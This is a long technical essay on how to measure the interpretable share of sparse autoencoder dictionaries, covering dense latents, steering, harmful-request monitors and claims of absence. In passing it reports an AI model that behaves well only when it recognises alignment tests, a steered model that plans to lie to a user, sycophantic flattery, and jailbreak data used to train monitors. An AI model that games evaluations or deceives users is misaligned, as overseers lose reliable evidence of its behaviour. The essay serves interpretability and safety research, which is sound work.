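Weighting latents by causal effect requires choosing an output measure, and the interpretable share can depend on that choice. Suppose ablating a sparse latent changes the score of the next token by 0.5 wherever the latent fires, and ablating a dense one changes it by 0.05. The interpretable share is then 68%. Now suppose researchers instead measure the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens, and ablation changes it by 0.05 for the sparse latent and 0.5 for the dense one. The share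 falls to 20%.

| Weight in the invented dictionary | Interpretable share |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Firing rate | 56% |
| Variance explained, latent held at its average | 47% |
| Increase in error, latent set to zero | 35% |
| Effect on the next token's score | 68% |
| Effect on the entropy of the prediction | 20% |

Every row uses the same judgments of the same latents.

### What dense latents do

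These figures assume that none of the dense latents is interpretable, which is probably too pessimistic. Sun and colleagues showed by retraining that the density comes from the model's activations. They also found that the number of dense latents levels off within the first 100,000 training steps, so longer training doesn't remove them. To find out what dense latents do, they took one Gemma Scope dictionary per layer of Gemma 2 2B and sorted its dense latents into six kinds, with an automated test for each kind.

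| Kind | What the latents track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 |
| Context-binding | The main idea of the passage, which differs from text to text | Over 75% of the changes caused by steering go the expected way |
| Nullspace | Parts of the activation vector with almost no direct effect on token scores | More than 0.2 of the encoder weight lies in those parts |
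| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or suppressed tokens share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | AUROC for predicting firing above 0.75 |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

Sun and colleagues estimate that they explained less than half of the dense latents. If 8 of the 20 dense latents in the invented dictionary were interpretable, the interpretable share weighted by firing rate would rise from 56% to 64%.

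A latent can belong to one of the six kinds and still be hard to interpret. At layer 25, the last layer, nullspace latents make up 40% of the dense latents and alphabet latents 20%. Alphabet latents have a meaning that anyone can check, but nullspace latents are hard to interpret from the text where they fire, and only some had a measurable effect on the model's predictions. The latents aligned with the main direction of variation generally had no obvious meaning either.

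Sun and colleagues counted 21 dense alphabet latents at layer 25. Since these are 20% of the dense latents, the dictionary of 16,384 has about 105 dense latents, or 0.6%. Each fires on more than a tenth of tokens, so on average more than ten are active per token. The number of dense latents is stable through the middle layers and rises in the last two, so a share weighted by firing rate could change with layer even if the sparse latents were equally interpretable at every layer.

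Context-binding latents are the hardest to score. In one text, one member of a pair at layer 12 fired on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, they fired on healthcare and on a press conference. To test whether the latents affect what the model writes, Sun and colleagues had Gemma continue a text with and without steering toward each member of a pair. A language model then judged which member's passages the continuation resembled. For the best pairs, the judge reached no verdict in 2% to 5% of cases when the passages came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

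Such a latent would probably fail an ordinary autointerpretation test for the same reason. Sun and colleagues suggest that it may act as a register, a slot that holds whichever idea is currently active, but acknowledge that it could instead represent some general property too abstract to describe. Either way, a fixed label such as "casinos" would be wrong.

Dense latents also tend to come in opposite pairs. Sun and colleagues measured this with a score that multiplies two cosine similarities and takes the highest product over all other latents $j$:

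$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\;\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_j)\,\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)$$

If two latents have encoder weights with a similarity of −0.97 and directions with a similarity of −0.95, the score is 0.92. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Activations can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents to represent both ends of one scale, such as "early in the sentence" and "late in the sentence". The 20 dense latents in the invented dictionary might therefore represent only ten properties, each varying by degree. Testing only whether a latent fires would capture little of that variation.

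Sun and colleagues don't claim that every dense latent is a unit of the model. Some may be noisy mixtures of several sparse features, and others may together cover the right region of activation space without any one of them matching a feature. The pairs also appeared in GPT-2 small and in TopK dictionaries, but the six kinds come almost entirely from one model and one set of dictionaries.

### How evenly a dictionary's latents are active

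A dictionary can have almost no dead latents and still concentrate most of its activity in a few of them. In their September 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues measured this with a quantity they call dictionary utilization. They added up each latent's activations over a set of test passages and divided by the total for all the alive latents in the sample, which gives each latent a share $q_i$. Utilization is then

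$$\text{utilization} = \frac{1}{N}\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\ln q_i\Big)$$

where $N$ is the number of alive latents in the sample. The exponential converts the entropy of the shares into an effective number of latents. If four latents each have a quarter of the activity, the effective number is 4 and utilization is 100%. If one has 97% and the others 1% each, the effective number is about 1.18 and utilization is 30%, although all four are alive.

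Wang and colleagues sampled 8,192 latents from each dictionary and used 2,048 pairs of neighboring passages. Their Cross-Chunk dictionary, which receives the average activation of one passage and learns to predict the average of its neighbor, had a utilization of 32.5%. They state that this was more than five times the utilization of the BatchTopK dictionary, which must therefore have been below 6.5%, although almost none of that dictionary's latents were dead.

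Low utilization isn't necessarily a defect. Common words and subjects come up more often than rare ones, so an accurate dictionary should have uneven activity. If the activity of 10,000 latents followed Zipf's law exactly, utilization would be about 7%, even if every latent perfectly matched one of the model's features. Part of the gap may also come from the unit of text. Averaging over a passage before encoding it removes much of the influence of the most common words, which probably evens out the activity.

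Utilization also doesn't depend on whether anyone can interpret the latents. If every latent in the invented dictionary fired at the same strength, utilization would be 47%, whatever the judge's verdicts. It is useful alongside the interpretable share because it indicates how far the unweighted and weighted shares could differ. At 100% utilization, weighting by total activation would make no difference.

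### Measuring causal effect

Researchers can ablate a latent and average the change in the output over all tokens or only over tokens where the latent fires. The second average is the latent's effect when active, and multiplying it by the firing rate gives the weight $c_i$.

The two averages can rank latents very differently. Suppose a latent for a dangerous chemical fires once in a million tokens and changes the next token's score by 5 when it does. Averaged over all tokens, its weight is 0.000005. A dense latent that fires on half of all tokens and changes the score by 0.05 has a weight of 0.025, which is 5,000 times larger. A share weighted by effect on ordinary text would therefore give the chemical latent almost no weight, although it may be the one a safety researcher cares about most.

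The effect of a latent when it is active also varies widely between kinds of latent. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that, even among latents for single tokens, ablating a number or digit latent lowered its token's score by an average of 0.52, compared with 0.06 for a content noun latent.

Ablation is slow because it takes a separate run for each active latent at each token. A 100-token prompt with 50 active latents per token would need 5,000 runs. Attribution estimates the effect of every latent with one forward and one backward run, but it is a linear approximation based on the gradient, so it can be badly wrong when the model's response levels off.

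For example, suppose two latents each add 3 to an internal quantity, and the model's output rises one-for-one with that quantity up to 3 and then stays flat. The total is 6, where the gradient is zero, so both latents have zero attribution. Ablating either one leaves 3, so the output doesn't change. Ablating both lowers the output by 3. Any share based on ablating latents one at a time gives too little weight to redundant latents.

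Attribution can also show how much of an answer passes through latents that people can interpret. Write $\mathbf{g}$ for the gradient of the answer's score and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ for the reconstruction error. The activation vector is the sum of the decoder's offset, the latents' contributions and the error, so

$$\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i+\mathbf{g}\cdot\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

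Suppose the offset contributes nothing, the interpretable latents contribute +4, the other latents −3 and the error +1. The net total is 2, so the interpretable latents contribute 200% of it, which is not a usable share. Ignoring the signs gives 4 out of 8, or 50%. Also leaving out the error gives 4 out of 7, or 57%. Anyone who reports the interpretable share of a traced computation needs to state how they treated the error and the signs.

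In the "Sacramento" example from Templeton and colleagues, the latents with the largest effects had clear labels, which could mean that the interpretable share is higher when researchers weight latents by effect. But the example lists only the top five latents for one prompt, and the many smaller effects it leaves out might add up to more than those five combined.

The nullspace latents show why the output measure matters. The model computes each token's score by multiplying its final activation vector by its output weights, and some directions hardly affect any score. Sun and colleagues ablated latents aligned with those directions and compared the effects with those of ablating 50 random latents. Some nullspace latents changed the prediction's entropy much more than the random ones did, and one had a particularly large effect.

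These latents probably act through a normalization step, which rescales the final vector according to its length before the model computes token scores. Suppose the part of the vector that affects token scores has length 3 and a perpendicular part that doesn't has length 4. The whole vector has length 5, so dividing by that length shrinks the first part to 0.6. Without the second part, the first would have length 1.0, the gaps between token scores would be larger, and the model would be more confident. Consistent with this, ablating one pair of nullspace latents lowered the entropy, and the effect shrank considerably when Sun and colleagues kept the scaling fixed. A list of the tokens these latents promote would have suggested that they have almost no effect.

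### Latents that respond to input and latents that change output

A latent's label usually describes the text where it fires, which may not indicate what happens when someone turns the latent up. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both sides for 100 random latents at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, or 6,800 in total. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turned the latent up strongly. They then recorded the rank $r$ and probability $p$ of the highest-ranked token from the list, before and after:

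$$S_{\text{out}} = \Big(1-\frac{r_{\text{after}}}{|V|}\Big)\,p_{\text{after}}-\Big(1-\frac{r_{\text{before}}}{|V|}\Big)\,p_{\text{before}}$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

Latents rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. A layer 8 latent that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Arad and colleagues saw no clear effect on the model's text when they amplified this latent moderately, but amplifying it further made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 latent that promotes "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

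Input scores were high in the first half of the model and output scores in the last third, while latents in between tended to score low on both. Latents that score low on both can still be useful, because both scores depend on a list of 20 tokens. For example, a latent for abandoning a plan might change how the model continues without favoring any particular words. An entropy-regulating latent would also score low.

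A random latent is therefore much less likely to steer a model well than the showcased ones suggest. Requiring an output score of at least 0.01 removed about 60% of the latents. The average number of listed tokens in the model's continuations was between 0.5 and 0.6 for all latents, and about 0.4 higher for those that remained. Removing the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. The test is partly circular, because the same 20 tokens are used both to calculate the output score and to measure success.

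Arad and colleagues also used AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges whether steered text contains the concept, is fluent and follows instructions. They report that selecting latents by output score improved steering with sparse autoencoders by a factor of two to three. That compares their results with the figures that the benchmark's creators had published. In their own runs, latents without selection already did better than the published figures:

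| Gemma 2 9B, AxBench score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Published result for sparse autoencoders | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Own run, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Own run, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Published result for prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Selection itself therefore improved the score by about 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The selected latents also cover only some of the benchmark's concepts, while the published results for prompting and other methods cover all of them. The study is still good evidence that latents differ greatly in how well they steer, but weaker evidence that sparse autoencoders match methods trained to steer.

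### Whether more interpretable dictionaries steer better

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared 90 whole dictionaries in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained the dictionaries across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity, with about 16,000 latents in each. For each dictionary, they averaged the autointerpretation scores of 1,000 latents. They then steered with 100 of these latents, chosen at random, and had a language model grade the results on the AxBench scale from 0 to 2.

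Kendall's $\tau$ between the rankings of dictionaries by interpretability score and by steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Without ties, $\tau$ is the share of dictionary pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.298 therefore means that the more interpretable dictionary steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

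The relationship between interpretability score and steering performance was strongest among the sparsest dictionaries, with a $\tau$ of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. It was close to zero or slightly negative at an L0 of 520 and above, but with only 15 dictionaries at each level, these values could easily be due to chance. An interpretability score therefore only weakly predicts how well a dictionary will steer, and it may not predict this at all for dictionaries with many active latents.

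Wang, Hu and colleagues also selected latents by how much turning them up changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Steering scores roughly doubled or more, rising from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, for example. But the researchers tried several groups of latents for each dictionary and kept the best one, which raises the score even if some of the differences between groups are noise.

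They then compared interpretability with the percentage gain from this selection and found a $\tau$ of −0.07, with an interval that includes zero. They conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the latents that steer best. This goes further than the result, because percentage gain depends on a dictionary's starting score, and more interpretable dictionaries tended to start higher, which left them less room for a large gain. A dictionary could be the most interpretable and steer best after selection, yet still show a small gain.

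In 2026, Wang and colleagues ran a different steering test on 1,000 latents from each dictionary. A judge scored each steered text from 0 to 100, with about 50 meaning no change, and the researchers kept each latent's best score from at least five steering strengths. Even if steering had no effect, noise would tend to push the average of these best scores above 50. The test is therefore better for comparing dictionaries than for estimating what share of latents can steer a model.

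None of these comparisons tests whether a particular interpretable latent has more effect than a particular uninterpretable one. Paulo and colleagues came closer, finding that latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on their intervention score. All these studies support measuring a latent's effect directly, whatever its label.

### Choosing a weight

| Question | Suitable weight | Main risk |
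|---|---|---|
| How much of the list of latents can people interpret? | None | Thousands of rare latents can hide a few that are always active |
| When a latent fires, how likely is it to be interpretable? | Firing rate | Faint firings count as much as strong ones |
| How much of the reconstruction comes from interpretable latents? | Variance explained | One large direction can dominate the result |
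| How much of the model's output depends on interpretable latents? | Causal effect | The result depends on the output measure, the text and whether latents back each other up |

Mistakes in the judgments affect all of the weighted shares, and mistakes about heavily weighted latents affect them most. In the invented dictionary, a wrong verdict on one dense latent changes the share weighted by firing rate by one percentage point, compared with 0.01 points for the unweighted share. Giving each latent a single verdict can also overstate how much is interpretable. If an explanation fits a latent's strong firings but only half of its weak ones, weighting by firing rate still counts every firing as interpretable.

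A training method can also raise a weighted share without making any remaining latent clearer. If a penalty on frequent firing removed the 20 dense latents and left the others unchanged, the share weighted by firing rate would rise from 56% to 70%. The information those latents carried would have to go into other latents or the reconstruction error. Comparisons of dictionaries trained with and without such a penalty should therefore also report reconstruction error.

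Weighted shares also need a different kind of sample. In the invented dictionary, the true share weighted by firing rate is 56%, but no likely sample of 100 latents drawn at random gives a figure near that. There is an 82% chance that the sample contains no dense latent, which gives an estimate of about 70%. With one dense latent the estimate is about 31%, and with two it is about 20%.

Researchers can avoid this by sampling firings instead of latents. They would pick a random case of a latent being active on a token, with every case in the text equally likely, and judge that latent. In a sample of 100 firings, about 20 would come from dense latents. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues published a view of every active latent, which allows something close to this.

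## What curated examples can establish and what only a sample can

A showcased latent can support an existence claim about a dictionary. A claim about what share of the dictionary is interpretable, however researchers weight that share, is a coverage claim. People make two other coverage claims about dictionaries, and evidence for one of the three is often weak evidence for the others.

### Four claims, stated exactly

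Let $D$ be the alive latents of a dictionary and $P$ a property, such as "fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge". The existence claim is that at least one latent in $D$ has $P$. The three coverage claims are about shares:

$$S_{\text{latents}}=\frac{\text{interpretable latents in } D}{\text{all latents in } D} \qquad S_{\text{concepts}}=\frac{\text{concepts in } C \text{ that have a latent}}{\text{all concepts in } C}$$

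$$S_{\text{behavior}}=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{interpretable}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}}$$

$C$ is the set of concepts the model has. The last share is calculated like the recovered loss that Bricken and colleagues measured, but $\mathcal{L}_{\text{interpretable}}$ is the loss when only the interpretable latents, not the whole dictionary, pass information to the later layers.

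| Claim | What would be enough to support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one latent has the property | One latent that passes tests for it on text that played no part in finding it | A check of every latent, or, for a named latent, a failed test |
| At least 70% of latents are interpretable | A random sample whose whole interval is above 70%, scored by a judge with known error rates | A random sample whose whole interval is below 70% |
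| At least 70% of the model's concepts have a latent | A random sample from a full list of those concepts, with a test of each matching latent | The same sample, if clearly fewer than 70% have one |
| At least 70% of the model's behavior is explained | A recovered share above 70% on varied text, using only interpretable latents | A recovered share below 70% on the same text |

The existence claim has to be tested on new text because a search through millions of latents can find a match by luck. Suppose 100 latents each fire on a random half of all prompts, regardless of topic. Each has a 1 in 64 chance of firing on three prompts about deception and staying silent on three others, so a search with those six prompts would find one or two matches on average. Testing those matches on twenty new prompts would almost certainly show that they don't track deception.

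A random sample can rarely refute an existence claim. If none of 100 random latents is striking, the 95% upper confidence limit on the striking share is about 3%, which still allows about 350,000 striking latents among 12 million.

The claim about concepts is the hardest to test, because nobody has the list $C$. Researchers can only test lists they choose themselves, such as the London boroughs, and the result applies only to that list. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nobody can decide in advance which concepts a dictionary will learn, and says that controlling the dictionary's completeness is nearly impossible.

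A dictionary's interpretable share can also be very high when all latents count equally and very low when they are weighted by how often they fire. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave an extreme example in 2025. In their hypothetical dictionary, most latents each detect one pair of neighboring words, and the few others reconstruct the model's activations but are not interpretable. Suppose there are 99,000 word-pair latents, each firing on one token in 100,000, and 1,000 others, each firing on half of all tokens. The interpretable share of latents is 99%. But on an average token, about one interpretable latent is active alongside 500 uninterpretable ones, so the share weighted by firing rate is about 0.2%, and almost none of the model's behavior would be explained.

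### From striking examples to the whole dictionary

Readers of a report on showcased latents may be tempted to reason like this:

1. Tests confirm that the dictionary has latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and the need to be alone.
2. If only a tiny share of the latents were this clear, the researchers would probably not have found so many.
3. So a large share of the latents are this clear.
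4. If a large share of the latents are clear, then researchers understand most of what the model represents.
5. So researchers understand most of what the model represents.

Premise 1 is true. Premise 2 would be true if the researchers had drawn latents at random, but they searched for them. If one latent in 100,000 were striking, a dictionary with 12 million alive latents would still contain 120 striking ones, and prompts and automated labels are good tools for finding them. Step 3 therefore doesn't follow, although its conclusion could still be true. Premise 4 is false because the share of latents can differ from the share of concepts, as it does in the imaginary word-pair dictionary.

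Bayes' rule makes the problem with premise 2 more precise. To update the odds between two hypotheses, we multiply them by how much more likely the evidence is under one than under the other. Suppose one hypothesis is that 75% of latents are striking and the other is that 25% are. If researchers draw 40 latents at random and 30 are striking, that result is $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, times more likely under the first hypothesis. If they instead search until they have 40 striking latents, they will succeed under both hypotheses, so the ratio is about 1 and the odds barely change.

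We can learn more from some searches than from others, however. If researchers list 32 boroughs before looking and report every failure, we learn how well the dictionary covers boroughs. We can learn even from an open-ended search if we know how many latents the researchers looked at before they found 40 good ones.

In its public summary of the 2024 Claude results, Anthropic wrote "We have identified how millions of concepts are represented inside Claude Sonnet", but displaying a few dozen latents can't establish that. The claim may well be true, since two million would be about 17% of the largest dictionary's alive latents, if each stood for a different concept. To establish it, researchers would need a pass rate from a random sample and a correction for overlap, because the same dictionary has eleven latents for San Francisco.

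In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers quotes the announcement and writes that just under half of the largest dictionary's 34 million units seem to be interpretable, cautioning that Claude did the interpreting. That can't be right for all 34 million, since about 65% of them were dead, and the audits by Templeton and colleagues gave no such share. Chalmers also mentions the missing boroughs, so his figure suggests that even a careful reader can easily come away with a pass rate from a report that doesn't give one.

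### From dull latents to unimportant examples

People who have browsed a dictionary at random may make the opposite mistake of assuming that the showcased latents can't matter much because they are rare. They may be right that most latents concern words and formatting and that the showcased ones are therefore rare, but the number of latents of a kind doesn't determine how much each one does.

Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word. A transformer can't do this, because the word stays in its input, but Claude replied that it had. The researchers noticed that a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When they held it at twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. The latent came from a dictionary of about a million, so a random sample of 100 would have had about a 0.01% chance of including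 it.

This result is enough to reject the argument that a latent is unimportant because few others resemble it. It doesn't establish that the latent normally controls whether Claude is honest. Holding a latent for openness and honesty at a high value also produced an accurate answer, and both interventions were artificial.

Latents too dull to showcase can still be useful. Smith and colleagues wanted to train a classifier to recognize harmful requests, and used latents to look for differences between their harmful and harmless examples. One of the latents that best separated the two sets seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, because every harmful example was an instruction. The researchers corrected the formatting differences before training, and doubted that they would have noticed this one with ordinary classifiers alone.

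### What a latent for deception is evidence of

Templeton and colleagues don't think the existence of latents about deception, power-seeking or biological weapons should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, since a wide range of training text will include many stories about betrayal and killer robots. They found it more interesting that researchers could discover these latents at scale and intervene on them.

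Part of the difficulty is that a short label leaves the property $P$ unclear. A latent labeled "sycophancy" could mean any of three things:

- The latent fires on flattering text.
- The latent makes the model flatter people.
- The model has a concept of sycophancy.

Templeton and colleagues have good evidence for the first two claims. The passages that activate the latent most strongly are lines of extravagant praise. When they held the latent at five times its maximum activation, Claude lavishly praised someone who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". Chalmers argues that the third claim doesn't follow, because a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. To him, sycophancy looks more like a disposition or character trait.

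For safety reasons, Templeton and colleagues want to know when these latents fire. A latent for secrecy might fire both when the model summarizes a spy novel and when it plans to hide something from a user. When they held their secrecy latent at five times its maximum, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user, which establishes that the latent can produce such a plan. To find out whether Claude makes such plans in ordinary use, researchers would need to record the latent's firings across many real conversations and know how many of these plans occur without it firing.

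### Steering needs one direction that works

Someone who wants to change one behavior needs a single direction that changes it without doing much else, even if the rest of the dictionary is hard to interpret. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misbehavior on Anthropic's alignment tests had fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well to pass them. Researchers who understood little else about what was happening inside the model subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to roughly 8%.

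The direction that worked best came from the difference between two contrasting prompts and was not a latent. So one good direction can be enough, but researchers who already know what they want to change may not need a dictionary to find it.

### Monitoring needs a latent that rarely misses

A monitor needs high sensitivity because it has to catch nearly all cases of a concept, and a showcase seldom measures sensitivity. Smith and colleagues tested this with classifiers for harmful requests in a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to follow instructions. They collected 4,046 training examples and made some deliberately hard by adding jailbreaks, which are phrases meant to trick a model into complying, to harmful requests. They also turned harmful text into harmless requests, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The final test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks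 and ways of turning harmful text into harmless requests that the classifiers had not seen.

A linear probe on the model's activations had an AUROC of more than 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. The best single latent couldn't fit the training examples. Probes on about 20 latents fit the training examples well but did distinctly worse than the probe on activations on the unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful latents would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

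Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the dictionary's full reconstruction. It lost about 0.002 of AUROC on familiar kinds of examples and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction was therefore missing some of the information that makes a monitor reliable under new conditions, and no choice of latents could have restored it.

These results count against the claim that the dictionary has one latent for harmful intent, at least as the datasets define it, but they don't establish why. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some. The linear probe succeeded, so the information was in the activations and easy to read.

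Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader test, with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks on Gemma 2 9B and a replication on Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks included recognizing basketball players and guessing whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task they trained several ordinary classifiers on the model's activations, and others on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. They then simulated a practitioner who picks the classifier that does best on validation data and uses it on new data. This avoids a form of cherry-picking in which researchers try many dictionaries and report the one that happened to do best on the final test.

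With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than when no latents were available. Latents also didn't improve the average when training data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabeled. On eight tasks where the test examples differed from the training ones, classifiers built on latents often did worse than ordinary ones.

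A single latent was sometimes enough to recognize a concept. To detect the phrase "living room" in text, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were. A classifier using only the top latent, which was for mentions of living rooms, did better on examples shifted from the training distribution than a classifier using all eight, one of which concerned materials for scientific experiments. But for recognizing politicians among historical figures, the researchers concluded that the classifier needed all eight. A report that shows only concepts with a latent of their own will therefore overstate how often one latent is enough.

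### Discovery can tolerate an unreliable latent

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) reply that these negative results all come from tasks where researchers already know which concept they want to detect, steer toward or remove. In these tasks, the dictionary is compared with methods designed for the purpose. It is also at a disadvantage in detection, because a reconstruction contains less information than the activations it approximates. They argue that dictionaries are better suited to finding concepts that nobody specified in advance.

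The main example is a study of how many readers different news headlines attracted. Researchers trained a dictionary on vectors representing the texts, kept the latents that predicted readership, and had a language model describe them. The descriptions became hypotheses, such as that headlines about protest attract more readers. These hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from topic models or from prompting a language model directly, and raters found them more helpful.

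After the search, researchers can check a hypothesis without the latent by labeling every headline for protest. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 headlines are about protest and get 120 clicks on average, while the rest get 100. A latent fires on only 300 of the protest headlines, chosen at random, and on nothing else. The headlines where it fires average 120 clicks and the others about 101.4, which is still a clear sign that protest headlines get more clicks. The latent's sensitivity is only 30%, which would be a serious failure in a monitor, but here labeling every headline recovers the 700 it missed.

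This is a good argument for using latents to generate hypotheses, and it explains why the same dictionary can be useful to one researcher and disappointing to another. But the resulting list may be incomplete. If no latent responds to a concept that affects readership, the method will miss it, and nobody will notice. The researchers can report that protest predicts readership, but not that it is the main predictor.

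The advantage in discovery is also less settled than the argument implies. One of the two positive results that Peng and colleagues describe in detail, an explanation of how a Claude model plans rhymes, came from methods that differ somewhat from ordinary sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods, such as reading the texts that most activated an ordinary linear probe, could match latents at spotting faulty labels and accidental patterns in a dataset.

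Smith and colleagues announced in 2025 that their team would give lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. They doubted that the method would transform interpretability and thought the field had invested too much in it, though they didn't call it useless. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda described the team's wider move from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on tasks where they can measure success. The team's later position is close to that of Peng and colleagues. Google DeepMind calls sparse autoencoders "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery" but recommends building a dataset when researchers know what they want to study.

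The two groups mostly agree about what the experiments found. They disagree about how many important problems involve concepts that nobody has thought of yet. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people who care mainly about known concepts have less reason to invest in dictionaries.

Studies of whether sparse dictionaries are useful also have a sampling problem. Kantamneni and colleagues observe that earlier positive results each examined a single application in detail, so they can establish only that the method is useful for some applications. Smith and colleagues add that one failure may only mean that researchers picked an unsuitable task. The 113 classification tasks are better evidence about typical performance than any one application, but they cover only one kind of use and aren't a random sample of the uses people might have for a dictionary.

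### Claims of absence need coverage

Suppose an auditor searches a dictionary for a latent about deceiving the model's overseers, finds none, and reports that the model has no such concept. This is the most demanding use of a dictionary, because the auditor needs to know how often the dictionary has a latent for a concept that is present in the model.

The London boroughs, about 60% of which had a latent, give a rough idea. Suppose the auditor starts out 50% confident that the concept is present, and a search would find its latent 60% of the time if it were. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that the concept is present is

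$$\frac{0.5\times 0.4}{0.5\times 0.4+0.5}\approx 29\%$$

If the concept is rare in text and the search would find it only 5% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only from 50% to 49%. Neither result would justify calling the model safe. The auditor also has to think of the concept before searching for it, and a dictionary may represent it through several latents whose labels don't mention deception.

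Chalmers suggests a "concept log", a running record of every latent that fires as a model works. Such a log could be a valuable list of things to investigate, but an entry would show only that a latent had fired. A missing entry would be even weaker evidence, since the dictionary might lack the relevant latent, the latent might be insensitive, or its label might be wrong. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. If Nanda is right, we will have to rely largely on other evidence to show that something is absent from a model.

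### What a report should disclose

Readers can match a report's evidence to its claims if the researchers state five things:

- **Population.** The model, layer and width, the number of alive latents, and the sample of text that defines "alive". If the researchers excluded rare or dense latents, they should state how many.
- **Search method.** The prompts, labels, rankings or browsing that led to each example, and whether the tests used new text.
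- **Number inspected.** How many latents the researchers looked at, how many they rejected and why, and how many concepts they searched for without success.
- **Random sample.** The number of latents drawn and passed, the interval, the judge and the rubric, with every failure counted and the same test run on a baseline such as the random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues.
- **Weights.** The unweighted share and at least one weighted share. Smith and colleagues recommend plotting interpretability scores both ways.

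The September 2026 census by Wang and colleagues is a good model for the fourth item because they counted every failure and printed the rubric and the intervals. Their test measures only one thing, but readers can tell exactly what it is.

For an invented dictionary, a full disclosure could fit in one paragraph:

> We trained 65,536 latents on layer 20, of which 61,000 fired in 10 million tokens. We read the descriptions of 600 latents, using 30 prompts on topics we chose in advance. We found a suitable latent for 19 of the 30 topics, and we show the eight clearest. We also drew 100 alive latents at random, and 62 passed our test (95% interval 52% to 71%), compared with 35 of 100 latents from a random dictionary. Of 100 random firings, 45 came from latents that passed.

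This paragraph shows that the eight examples are curated, that searches failed for more than a third of the chosen topics, and that interpretable latents make up a smaller share of firings than of the list of latents. Most of the extra work is judging 200 latents from the two dictionaries and the latents behind 100 firings, which takes much less effort than training a dictionary or reading 600 descriptions.
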